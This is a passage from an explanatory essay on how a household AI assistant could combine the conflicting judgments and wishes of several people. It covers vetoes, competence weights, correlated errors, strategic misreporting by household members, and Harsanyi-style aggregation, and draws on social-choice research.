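A probability of 86 percent is not enough to justify the reminder if a wrong dose could do serious harm. The odds are about 6 to 1, so the assistant should send the reminder only if a wrong dose is less than six times as bad as a missed one. Over 1,000 evenings, Ana and Ben would clash in this way about 42 times. Following the specialists would cause about 6 wrong doses, and respecting the joint refusal about 36 missed ones. If a wrong dose is ten times as bad as a missed one, respecting the refusal does less harm.

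If Ana and Ben both accept both conditions, the odds that the child needs the dose rise to 14 to 1, which is enough to justify the reminder at that level of risk. The household can therefore rely on its specialists by default and still let a unanimous refusal stop a risky action. Dietrich and List mention such rights, calling them "alienable" because they give way when they conflict with other rights or with unanimous judgments.

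The joint refusal may also contain information missing from the answers about the reasons. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List imagines the board of a space agency deciding whether a shuttle is safe. Each member is more likely than not to notice that something is wrong, but less likely than not to identify the faulty part. A large board will probably approve an unsafe shuttle if it votes on one part at a time, but will probably stop it if it votes on the shuttle as a whole. Similarly, Ana and Ben may both have noticed that the child is unusually drowsy. Ana thinks the last dose is still working, and Ben thinks the fever has gone. Both are responding to the same warning sign, which the assistant would miss if it divided the question by topic.

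A veto also gives people an honest way to object. The dose requires both conditions, so either specialist can stop it by answering no to their own question. List distinguishes people who care mainly about the final decision from people who care mainly about the reasons for it. If Ben cares mainly about the decision and believes there is no fever, he may tell the assistant that too few hours have passed when he knows that enough have, leaving it with a false record of the last dose. He has less reason to lie if he can say "I don't think she should have it" and know that a joint refusal counts.

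When an action would do harm if it were wrong and can wait a few minutes, the assistant should share information instead of choosing between the two principles. It can tell Ana that Ben, who gave the last dose, thinks enough hours have passed, and tell Ben what the thermometer showed. Dietrich and List prove that the paradox disappears if even one person adopts the specialists' answers on all matters outside their own. That person's opinions are then consistent, and they include every specialist's answer and everything on which everyone agrees.

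If Ana accepts what Ben says about the hours, she will support the dose, and the objection will no longer be unanimous. If she still objects, she may know something that Ben doesn't, for instance that Carla gave the child a dose before leaving for work. If both people still refuse after hearing each other's evidence, their refusal deserves much more weight than the original one, because it no longer comes from each not knowing what the other knew.

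The assistant should collect both people's answers before it shares them. Terzopoulou and Endriss consider people who want their answers to match the group's. They do best by answering honestly as long as they don't know what the others think, but once they know, they can copy the group's answer. If Ben first hears that Ana thinks it is too soon, he may go along with her on the question he knows most about.

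The veto should not cover actions such as calling a doctor, where doing nothing is more dangerous. Suppose the household has agreed to call only when two symptoms are both present, and Ana has noticed one and Ben the other. If both say no because each guesses that the symptom they haven't noticed is absent, their agreement should not stop the call.

### People who have no view

Carla may have no opinion about the last dose, and the assistant shouldn't push her to guess. Under the most accurate rule that Terzopoulou and Endriss find for incomplete answers, the assistant takes a weighted vote on each reason and derives the action from the results. People who judged only one reason get more weight than people who judged both, because their accuracy is higher. Anyone who says nothing about a reason doesn't affect the vote on that reason.

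Voting rules have to specify how to treat people who give no opinion. *Collective Decision Making with Incomplete Individual Opinions* distinguishes several kinds of quota rules, including absolute quotas, marginal quotas, and quotas that vary with the number of judgments people report. Suppose only Ana, who read the thermometer, has an opinion on whether there is a fever. Under an absolute quota of two yeses, her yes is not enough, so Ben's and Carla's silence has the same effect as voting no. Under a marginal quota that requires only more yeses than noes, the household accepts her judgment.

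*Liquid Democracy* (2016) requires that nobody abstain on an issue that their other answers already settle, so people's answers about the reasons for an action can commit them to a view on the action itself. If Carla says there is no fever, she must oppose the dose, whatever she thinks about the hours. If she says there is a fever but has no view on the hours, she can't yet have a view on the dose.

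A vote on the action is therefore a poor way to combine specialists' knowledge. Someone who knows about only one of the two conditions can oppose the dose or abstain, but cannot support it. If Ana reports only that the child has a fever and Ben reports only that enough hours have passed, neither can vote for the dose, although together they know that the child needs it. Under division by topic, the assistant combines their answers and sends the reminder.

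People can also prevent the clash between specialists and unanimity by leaving some questions unanswered. Dietrich and List prove that the two are compatible if at least one person has no opinions that could conflict with the other specialists' answers, provided that those answers can't contradict each other. Ana could prevent the clash over the dose by reporting the fever and saying that she doesn't know about the hours. She would then have no view on the dose, so the refusal wouldn't be unanimous. The assistant should make it as easy to answer "I don't know" as yes or no.

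But the assistant shouldn't treat people as specialists just because they answer only one question. Terzopoulou and Endriss show how people who want the group to adopt their judgments could exploit this. Suppose Ben and Carla have each thought about both conditions and disagree about the hours. If both answer everything, their votes count equally and a coin toss decides. If Carla doesn't give her opinion about the fever, the assistant assumes she concentrated on the hours, gives her answer about them more weight and follows it. When the assistant decides in advance who answers what, people who want the household's view of the reasons to match their own can't gain from lying.

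Sometimes the specialist doesn't answer. Suppose Ben's phone is off, Ana reports a fever, and Ana and Carla both guess that enough hours have passed. Their guesses make that 69 percent likely, so the probability that the child needs the dose is about 66 percent, compared with 90 percent if Ben had confirmed the hours. The assistant should keep trying to reach Ben before it sends a reminder. If Ana had found no fever, the assistant wouldn't need to call him, because her answer alone would rule out the dose.

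## How the assistant could learn who is reliable

Log-odds weights and division by topic both require a figure for each person's competence, which no household has in advance. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that the classic result on log-odds weights assumes competences are known rather than estimated. An assistant could estimate competences from answers that someone later checks, or from how often people agree with each other.

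### Track records

The assistant can note who was right when a plumber opens the wall or a thermometer shows whether someone has a fever. A short record is unreliable, though. If Carla's true competence is 0.7 and the assistant has checked 20 of her answers, the share she got right has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10. Anything from 10 to 18 right answers would be unsurprising. Ten would give her a log-odds weight of zero, whereas 18 would give her 2.20, the weight of an expert.

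*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) compares two people doing small paid tasks online. One got 1 of 3 tasks wrong and the other got 10 of 30 wrong, so both have an estimated error rate of one third. By the standard formula, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 8 to 75 percent for the first worker and from 21 to 48 percent for the second. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of the estimate would take about 240 checked answers, far more than most households will ever have on a single topic such as hoses.

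Short perfect records cause the most trouble. Someone with a competence of 0.7 has a 17 percent chance of getting five out of five right. The raw estimate of their competence would then be 100 percent and their weight would be infinite, so they would decide every question on the topic.

The usual remedy, which statisticians call shrinkage, is to pull all the estimates towards a common value. For example, the assistant can start everyone with ten imaginary answers, seven right and three wrong, and add the real ones to them. Five out of five then becomes 12 out of 15, or 0.8, and 18 out of 20 becomes 25 out of 30, or 0.83. Everyone's vote starts with the same weight, and the weights come to differ only as evidence builds up.

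The table applies this to two earlier examples, the hose (competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6) and the leftover chicken (0.8, 0.7 and 0.7). It gives the household's average accuracy, assuming the assistant has 20 checked answers from each person and their errors are independent.

| Basis for the weights | Hose | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 79% | 83% |
| Raw track records | 89% | 80% |
| Track records with shrinkage | 88% | 82% |
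| True competences | 90% | 83% |

Weights from a short record help a lot when one person knows far more than the others, but do slightly worse than equal votes when people know similar amounts. For the chicken, weights from raw records let one person's vote decide in nearly half of all cases, although a plain majority would be more accurate. About one time in nine, that person is Ben or Carla. Shrinkage reduces the share of cases decided by one person to about a fifth.

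The weights don't have to be accurate to be useful. Abramowitz and Mattei consider a judge who never sees the right answers and rates experts by how often they agree with the judge's own opinion. In their example of five experts, ideal weights let the best expert decide alone. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time would rate the best expert at 0.58 and the weakest at 0.52. Those ratings are much too close together, but a vote weighted using them is right 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for ideal weights and 82 percent for equal votes.

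Romaniega Sancho proves a similar result for very large groups, using weights that rise with competence up to some maximum but include random errors. As the group grows, the weighted majority becomes almost certain to be right, even if most members are usually wrong. The result holds if some members are better than chance, the weights rise steeply enough with competence, and the range of the weights is wide compared with the errors. The proof needs the errors to average out over many independent voters, so it offers no guarantee for a home of three.

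Romaniega Sancho also warns against judging reliability by general intelligence instead of track record. In one experiment, people who were good with numbers read data about a skin treatment more accurately than others. When the same data appeared to be about gun control, answers split along party lines and people who were good with numbers did worse. A later replication confirmed the political bias but was less clear about the role of numeracy. Ben's engineering degree may be weak evidence of whether he judges the electricity bill fairly.

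The assistant may do better to adjust how far it trusts each person than to ignore whoever has the worst record. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares these approaches for panels of AI models that grade other models' work. With a fixed number of checked answers, adjusting how far to trust every judge usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate ones.

### Estimating competence from agreement

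Nobody learns who was right about many household questions, because people just eat the chicken or throw it away. Doctors faced the same problem with diagnoses. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how reliable clinicians are from their conflicting judgments. It starts with a guess at each correct answer, such as the majority's, and scores each person against those guesses. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to people who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, note that Dawid and Skene admitted they didn't know how accurate the estimates were.

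With three people and independent errors, a short formula does the same job. Let a person's reliability be *r* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

*p*_A *p*_B + (1 − *p*_A)(1 − *p*_B) = (1 + *r*_A *r*_B)/2.

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of their reliabilities. If *c* stands for that number, then *c*_AB = *r*_A *r*_B, *c*_AC = *r*_A *r*_C and *c*_BC = *r*_B *r*_C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels Ben and Carla:

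*r*_A² = *c*_AB × *c*_AC / *c*_BC.

Suppose the assistant doesn't know the correct answers to a set of questions about leftovers, but it knows that Ana agrees with Ben on 62 percent of them and with Carla on 62 percent, while Ben and Carla agree on 58 percent. The three values of *c* are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. Ana's squared reliability is 0.24 × 0.24/0.16 = 0.36, so her reliability is 0.6 and her competence is 0.8. Ben's squared reliability is 0.24 × 0.16/0.24 = 0.16, so his reliability is 0.4 and his competence is 0.7. Carla's figures are the same as Ben's.

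With only two people, the assistant can't tell how reliable each one is from how often they agree. If Ana and Ben agree 62 percent of the time, Ana could be right 80 percent of the time and Ben 70 percent, or the reverse, or Ana could always be right and Ben right 62 percent of the time. A couple's assistant therefore needs some answers that have been checked.

Even three people aren't always enough to work out who is reliable. If Carla guesses, she agrees with each of the others half the time, however reliable they are. Competences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, since people who are usually wrong agree with each other too. Bonald and Combes therefore assume that at least three people do better or worse than guessing and that average competence is above 0.5.

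The formula also needs many questions. In this example, it takes about 120 to estimate Ana's competence with a standard error of 0.10, compared with 16 if the answers can be checked. With 20 questions, there is a 30 percent chance that Ben and Carla agree on half or fewer, in which case the formula gives no usable estimate. Bonald and Combes show that the number of questions needed grows with the fourth power as reliability falls, so people who are right 60 percent of the time require roughly sixteen times as many as people who are right 70 percent of the time. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which applies the same formula to noisy labels for training machine learning systems, gives an error bound that also rises steeply as reliability falls.

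Joglekar and colleagues tested their version of the formula on groups of three people drawn from real data. Some had judged whether two sports photos showed the same athlete, and others were students grading coursework. At the usual confidence levels, the intervals contained the actual error rates about as often as they should. This held even though people tended to make mistakes on the same hard questions, so moderate correlation between their errors may not matter much.

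### When two people repeat one source

Severe departures do distort the estimates. Suppose again that Ben and Carla both go by the date on the packet and so always agree. Ana still agrees with each of them on 62 percent of questions, but *c*_BC is now 1. The formula gives Ana a squared reliability of 0.24 × 0.24/1, which lowers her estimated competence from 0.8 to 0.62. It gives Ben 0.24 × 1/0.24 = 1, so he and Carla each get an estimated competence of 1, which would make them infallible.

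| How often Ben and Carla share a source | Estimate for Ana (true value 0.8) | Estimate for Ben and Carla (true value 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Half the time | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Always | 0.62 | 1.00 |

In the last two rows, the assistant would give the most weight to the wrong people. When Ben and Carla always share a source, it would follow them every time and be right in 70 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent if it followed Ana.

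Evidence that misleads everyone, by contrast, makes everyone look too reliable, because the agreement formula also counts being wrong together as agreement. In the earlier version of the chicken example, the smell was misleading on a fifth of evenings. The formula would then put Ana's reliability at 0.92 and the others' at 0.78, when their true values are 0.8 and 0.7. The ranking would still be correct.

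According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), most successors to Dawid and Skene's method still assume that errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. The paper instead models the links between AI judges directly. A household of three people has too little data for this approach, because three pairwise agreement rates can't determine both how reliable each person is and how their errors are linked.

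The assistant can detect shared errors by checking people's answers against what happened. If a few dinners spoil because Ben and Carla were wrong on the same evenings, the assistant can learn that both make mistakes and that their mistakes tend to coincide. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) recommend this approach for AI judges, using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy and find shared mistakes.

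### How much correlated views are worth

Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent votes a group is worth with the formula

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent votes.

In the main test, ten AI judges chose the better of two answers. The correlation between them was 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to about 1.4. If Ana and Ben each ask a different chatbot about the chicken, the assistant shouldn't treat the replies as two independent opinions. But the formula measures lost information and doesn't predict accuracy. The majority of the three leading models was right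 93 percent of the time, because each model was right more than 90 percent of the time on its own.

Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review earlier work on the same problem in voting. Boland and colleagues showed in 1989 that one influential source, or opinion leader, can limit a group's accuracy however large the group is. Ladha worked out in 1992 how competent people must be, given the correlation between their votes, for a majority to be right more often than the average member. Negative correlation helps because when one person is wrong, another is more likely to be right. Kaniovski added in 2010 that groups with the same competences and correlations between pairs can still differ greatly in accuracy.

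In Braha and de Aguiar's own model, people's opinions become correlated because they talk to each other. People with no information of their own repeatedly copy someone they meet, either another undecided person or a leader whose view never changes. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla hear five leaders, three of them right and two wrong. Each listener ends up right 60 percent of the time. Their majority would be right 64.8 percent of the time if they listened only to the leaders, but 62.9 percent if they also copied each other. The loss is much larger in a very large group, where the majority would be right 69 percent of the time with copying and almost always without it.

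In the simulations, people with many connections also become secondary opinion leaders and lower the majority's accuracy. At home, that could be whoever passes news on to everyone else. The model shows how repeating a view can make it look better supported than it is, but it leaves out any exchange of reasons, so it doesn't show that discussion is harmful.

The easiest safeguard is to ask "How do you know?" and store the source with the answer. Suppose Ben and Carla both say the hose leaks. If Carla says she heard it from Ben, the assistant has one report of a leak, but if she says she felt water, it has two. The assistant can also record how accurate each source has been, and may learn that the packet date is a poor guide to whether chicken is safe, whoever quotes it.

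If the assistant knows people's sources, it can also tell when to stop using the agreement formula. If Ben and Carla share a source, the household has only two independent opinions, which is too few for the formula. But people don't always remember where they heard something, and two people who name different websites may be quoting the same original article.

### When people misreport what they think

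All these estimates assume that people say what they believe, but someone who wants to stop an action may lie. In the original dose example, if the household votes on the reasons, the assistant sends the reminder even though Ben thinks the last dose was too recent. Ben also thinks there is a fever, but if he joins Carla in denying it, the household votes two to one that there is no fever and the assistant sends nothing. If the household votes on the action instead, Ben has no reason to lie, because he can vote no.

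Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote, which depends only on the voting rule, from the incentive, which also depends on what people care about. The lie helps Ben if he is "outcome-oriented" and cares only about the dose. If he is "reason-oriented", the lie can only move the household away from his own view of the fever. Dietrich and List show that voting on the reasons is more vulnerable to manipulation than voting on the action, because it is safe only if people are reason-oriented. If everyone is outcome-oriented, the two votes lead to the same decisions in equilibrium.

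They also prove that, for questions connected like these, no rule can both prevent manipulation and meet a few other mild conditions. In a home with two adults, the only rule that removes every opportunity for manipulation and still answers every question is to let one of them decide. Requiring unanimity also prevents manipulation but leaves some questions unanswered.

Track records offer some protection against lying. If a thermometer later shows a fever, the assistant counts Ben's false answer as a mistake and gives his word less weight on fevers. But one lie has little effect on his record. If he has been right 14 times out of 20, another mistake lowers his record from 70 to 67 percent, so he could be honest about small matters and lie when he cares most about the outcome.

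People can also gain influence by overstating their confidence. If the assistant took Carla at her word, she could raise her log-odds weight from 0.41 to 4.60 by claiming to be 99 percent sure instead of 60 percent. The assistant should rely on how often she has been right at each level of confidence, as in the earlier example where she felt water under the hose. It can also show her a score that rewards honesty, such as a penalty equal to the squared gap between her stated probability and the result (1 if she was right, 0 if not). If she is really 60 percent sure, her average penalty is 0.24 if she says so and 0.39 if she says 99 percent. The score helps only if she cares about it. Much overstatement isn't deliberate, and Romaniega Sancho notes that people in experiments typically overestimate their chance of being right.

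### Learning wishes from costly actions

The assistant can't detect an exaggerated wish by checking answers, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Suppose the assistant sets the heating to the average of what people ask for. Ana wants 20 degrees and Ben wants 22, so honest requests give 21. If Ben asks for 24 instead, the average rises to 22, the temperature he wanted.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for robots. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot serves one person and has to infer what they want from what they do. In the multi-principal version, the robot serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person tries to maximise only their own payoff, so each may want to mislead the robot. Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that quickly finds the best misleading demonstration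 for a common method of learning from demonstrations. In such a demonstration, a person acts as if they like or dislike something more than they do.

A theorem by Allan Gibbard limits what a better rule could achieve. If people may have any preferences, the only rules that always make honesty each person's best strategy are those that allow just two outcomes, those that let one person choose, and random mixtures of such rules. None of these suits a household deciding on a temperature.

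Fickinger and colleagues avoid the theorem by having the robot learn from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. If Ben has to live at 24 degrees while the assistant learns what he likes, exaggerating makes him uncomfortable. They prove that if people care enough about the consequences of their own demonstrations, compared with what the robot does later, being honest is their best strategy under any rule.

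Smaller losses also discourage lying. Suppose three people each vote for one of three options, and ties are broken at random. Carla values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two people have voted for her second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for her second choice makes it win and gives her 0.4. If she first has to live with the option she votes for, she loses 0.1 by lying and gains only 0.07. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that people could gain by lying in a third of possible cases when they only announce a choice, and in a ninth when their own demonstration matters as much as the robot's decision. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, proves that a longer learning period also makes lying less worthwhile.

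The method works less well when people hold mistaken beliefs. If Ben never runs the washing machine because he thinks the hose leaks, an assistant that learns only from his behaviour may conclude that he doesn't care about clean clothes. It would still have to ask him why. People also have unequal chances to show what they want, since someone who is home all day can demonstrate a preference for a warm house more often than someone who works late. The method is also wrong for decisions about medicine, because nobody should have to give a dose to show what they want.

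Even when people choose honestly, the assistant may not learn which option is a good compromise. Suppose Ana gives running the washing machine at six o'clock a value of 0.6, at eight 0.4 and at ten 0, while Ben gives the same times 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Eight o'clock has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but Ana always chooses six and Ben always chooses ten, so the assistant never sees either choose eight. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the assistant should carry out a person's choice only the first time they make it. Ana would then have to choose eight o'clock next, and the assistant would learn her second choice as well as her first.

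## When people differ in what they want as well as in what they believe

Knowing more makes someone a better judge of the facts, but most instructions mix a judgment about the facts with a wish. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to keep the flat at 10 degrees on a frosty night, Ben asks for 16 and Carla asks for 20. The assistant can't tell from the three numbers alone who is worried about something and who just likes a warm bedroom.

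### Splitting an instruction into a claim and a wish

Decision theorists describe a person's choice using the probability the person gives to each way things might turn out and the value they put on each outcome. Mongin (2015) points out in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that, in the standard theory, only these two things can justify preferring one action to another. An assistant can separate the probabilities from the values by asking a factual question and then asking what the person would want under each possible answer. Here the factual question is whether a water pipe in the outside wall will freeze at 10 degrees.

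| | Will the pipe freeze at 10 degrees? | Setting wanted if it won't | Setting wanted if it will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | 10 | 16 |
| Ben | Yes | 10 | 16 |
| Carla | No | 20 | 20 |

Ana and Ben gave different instructions, but they want the same thing and disagree only about the pipe. Carla agrees with Ana about the pipe but wants a much warmer room.

Log-odds weights apply only to the question of whether the pipe will freeze. If the three judge pipes as accurately as hoses (0.9 for Ben, 0.6 for the others) and the prior probability of freezing was 50 percent, the probability that the pipe will freeze is now 80 percent. That practically rules out 10 degrees, and by her own answer Ana should now want 16. Whether 16 or 20 is more pleasant has no correct answer, so Ben's 90 percent accuracy doesn't apply to that choice. If the assistant applied his plumbing weight to his whole instruction,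 he would also choose the temperature on mild nights, when no pipe can freeze.

Some statements need to be split further into facts and preferences. "A burst pipe would be a disaster" covers both the repair bill, which a plumber can estimate, and how much the speaker would hate a week of builders, which only the speaker can report. If Carla says that 20 degrees is healthier, she is making a factual claim that could be wrong, so the assistant can ask whether she would still want 20 if it were no healthier than 16.

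### Adding up wishes when people agree on the facts

Once everyone accepts the same probabilities, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 implies that the assistant must rank uncertain prospects by a weighted sum of the individual utilities, provided two conditions hold. First, each person, and the assistant on the household's behalf, must rank prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Second, the assistant must follow the ex ante Pareto principle, which ranks one prospect above another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

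*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the sum with very little mathematics. Adapted to the invented household, the argument compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both Ana and Carla a treat and tails gives neither a treat. In the second, heads gives only Ana a treat and tails gives only Carla one. Each person has the same chance of a treat in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. If the outcome where nobody gets a treat is worth 0 on the household's scale, the first toss is worth half the value of treating both. The second is worth half the value of treating only Ana plus half the value of treating only Carla. The value of treating both must therefore equal the value of treating only Ana plus the value of treating only Carla.

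For the heating, suppose the three people score the possible outcomes from 0 to 10.

| | 10 degrees, pipe holds | 10 degrees, pipe bursts | 16 degrees | 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 18 | 16 |

If the chance of freezing is 80 percent, 10 degrees is worth only 4.2, so the assistant should choose 16. It should choose 10 only if the chance is below one in seven.

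Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights, which can change the result. If Carla's scores counted for a little over a third more than the others', 20 degrees would win. One option is to rescale everyone's scores to span the same range and then add them up. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024), Brandl derived this rule from axioms in 2021. A common range limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it, since Carla could still get her way by scoring 16 degrees at 0.

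Philosophers have also objected to the theorem itself. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a standard objection that utilities built from people's choices between gambles may not measure how well off those people are. Others accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are uncertain. This second objection is much more serious when people disagree about the probabilities.

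### When people bet on their beliefs

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out how Harsanyi's result changes when people hold different beliefs. They had shared machines in mind, including domestic robots controlled by a family. In an earlier version, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked how a couple's robot should compromise between its owners' commands, and warned that owners who can't agree on a policy may buy separate robots that compete.

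A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. Critch and Russell let each person judge this by their own beliefs. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

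The robot could give Alice and Bob half the cake each, which each values at 20. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each thinks this bet gives them a 90% chance of getting the whole cake, which they value at 30. Each therefore expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers the bet to an equal split.

No robot that adds up their utilities with fixed weights can carry out the bet. If both people have more than a third of the weight, it always splits the cake. If one has more than two thirds, that person gets all of it, whatever its colour. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal policy has to choose, at each step, the action that maximises

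*w*₁ × P₁ × E₁ + *w*₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability Alice originally gave to everything the robot has observed so far, and E₁ is how much she would now expect to get from the action. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for Bob.

Suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so her interests now count nine times as much as his, and she gets the cake. If they had the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ would always be equal and the weights would never shift, which gives Harsanyi's result again.

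The proof relies on an imaginary person who doesn't know whether the world works as Alice believes and only her interests matter, or works as Bob believes and only his do. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it would be best for this person under some starting odds. When new evidence makes one of these worlds more probable by Bayes' rule, the interests that matter in that world gain weight.

Small disagreements don't always lead to a bet. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 percent sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and the robot would split the cake instead. But the effect of small disagreements builds up. If two events that Alice thought 60 percent likely and Bob thought 40 percent likely both happen, her share of the weight rises from 50 to 69 percent, which is enough to give her the whole of the next cake.

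### Why this makes a poor household rule

Suppose the assistant uses this rule for the heating. Carla expects frost on 60 percent of winter nights and Ana on 30 percent, and they start with equal weights. Carla has 87 percent of the weight after ten nights with six frosts, and 99.7 percent after thirty nights with eighteen. The bedroom is now as warm as Carla likes it, because she was better at predicting frost. With log-odds weights, her better predictions would have given her more say about the weather instead of about what is pleasant.

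Ana would lose less if she were less sure of herself. If she had given Carla's figure even a 10 percent chance of being right, her beliefs would always have given the observations at least a tenth of the probability that Carla's did, so Carla's share could never have exceeded 91 percent. People who are both wrong and confident therefore lose the most under this rule, even though their wishes may be reasonable.

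The loser of the cake bet also gets nothing. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if people stay willing to uphold it after it has settled their bets. They leave it to later work to address the case where people keep some control over the machine. People at home nearly always keep some control. Ana, for example, can get out of bed and turn the heating down.

Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which they call a "persistent disagreement" and treat as critical to the result. Mongin cites a theorem by Robert Aumann showing that two people who start from the same probabilities and know each other's current ones can't keep disagreeing. So a lasting disagreement between ideally rational people must come from different starting probabilities. But many disagreements at home arise because one person saw something the other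 didn't, like the fresh caulk on the kitchen counter. If an assistant settled the caulk dispute as a bet, it would reward one person for having been in the room, when it could have told the other about the caulk.

Even when Alice and Bob really disagree, they cannot both be right to expect more from the bet than from an equal split. Alice does better with the bet only if the chance of a red cake is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each can expect 15 from the bet but would get 20 from the split.

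### Agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs

Mongin uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people prefer the same action for reasons that contradict each other. In his example, a poor country is deciding whether to let an international organisation build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the traditional way of life, which they dislike. The rest want it because they expect that way of life to survive, which they would welcome. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build.

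The same thing could happen with a thermostat with two programs, one that keeps the bedroom cool and one that keeps it warm. Ana wants a cool room and is 80 percent sure that "eco" is the cool program. Carla wants a warm room and is 80 percent sure that "eco" is the warm one. Both ask for "eco", but one of them will be disappointed. This differs from the clash between specialists and unanimity, where people wanted the same thing and disagreed only about the facts.

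Mongin argues that whoever decides for a group needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The assistant can draw only on Ana's and Carla's reasons, and these conflict. Their agreement doesn't show whether "eco" is the right choice. The assistant should tell them what the program does and ask again.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a grimmer case. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each must think his chance of winning is above five in six, and they can't both be right. Whatever the true odds, the duel has a combined expected value of −4.

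If the assistant doesn't have to honour agreements like these, it doesn't need to shift weight towards the better forecaster, because Critch and Russell's theorem depends on honouring all of them. They would reply that Alice and Bob both want the bet, and that refusing it leaves each of them worse off in their own judgment. That is a serious objection when two companies are signing a contract, but it is weaker when an assistant is supposed to look after both people and can see that at least one of them is making a mistake.

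Mongin goes further and argues that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, and the other group does the reverse. He still denies that their agreement settles the matter. This seems too strict for a home. People who want a window open for different reasons, as in the earlier example, all get what they expect. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a more useful test, based on the idea that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. They count a unanimous preference only if some belief that everyone could share would justify it for each person. The open window passes this test, and the cake bet and the duel fail it.

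### Separate weights for facts and for wishes

An assistant that honours every unanimous preference has a further problem if it also holds one consistent view of the facts. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, recounts earlier proofs that doing both leads to dictatorship when people's beliefs differ. Critch and Russell avoid this only because their robot has no view of its own and judges each person's interests by that person's beliefs. Nakamura shows that the problem remains when people's beliefs are vaguer and they find some probabilities more plausible than others. Someone's wishes must get zero weight unless there is a set of probabilities that everybody finds most plausible. If discussion brings Ana's best guess about the pipe to 65 percent and leaves Ben's at 70, they still don't agree closely enough.

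Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore restrict the Pareto principle to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the events involved. If everyone is indifferent between two such choices, the group must be too. They proved that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its values are a weighted sum of its members' values and its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities. The two sets of weights can differ, so Ben can have most of the weight on whether the pipe will freeze and a third of the weight on how warm the flat should be.

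Averaging is a poor way to combine the probabilities, though. Ben saying that the pipe will freeze would by itself justify a probability of 90 percent, and Ana or Carla saying so would justify 60 percent. If all three said so independently, no average of these probabilities could exceed 90 percent, but Bayes' rule would give 95 percent because each answer adds evidence.

People can also agree on a probability only because each of them lacks information that another has. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, and the same thing can happen with heating. Suppose the heating has a boost button that turns the boost on with one press and off with the next. People rarely use it. Ana pressed it this morning and Ben pressed it at noon, and neither knows about the other's press. Both tell the assistant that the boost is probably on. An assistant that knows how the button works, and knows that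 each would say this only after pressing it, should conclude that the boost is off. If Ana and Ben heard each other's answers, they could work this out too.

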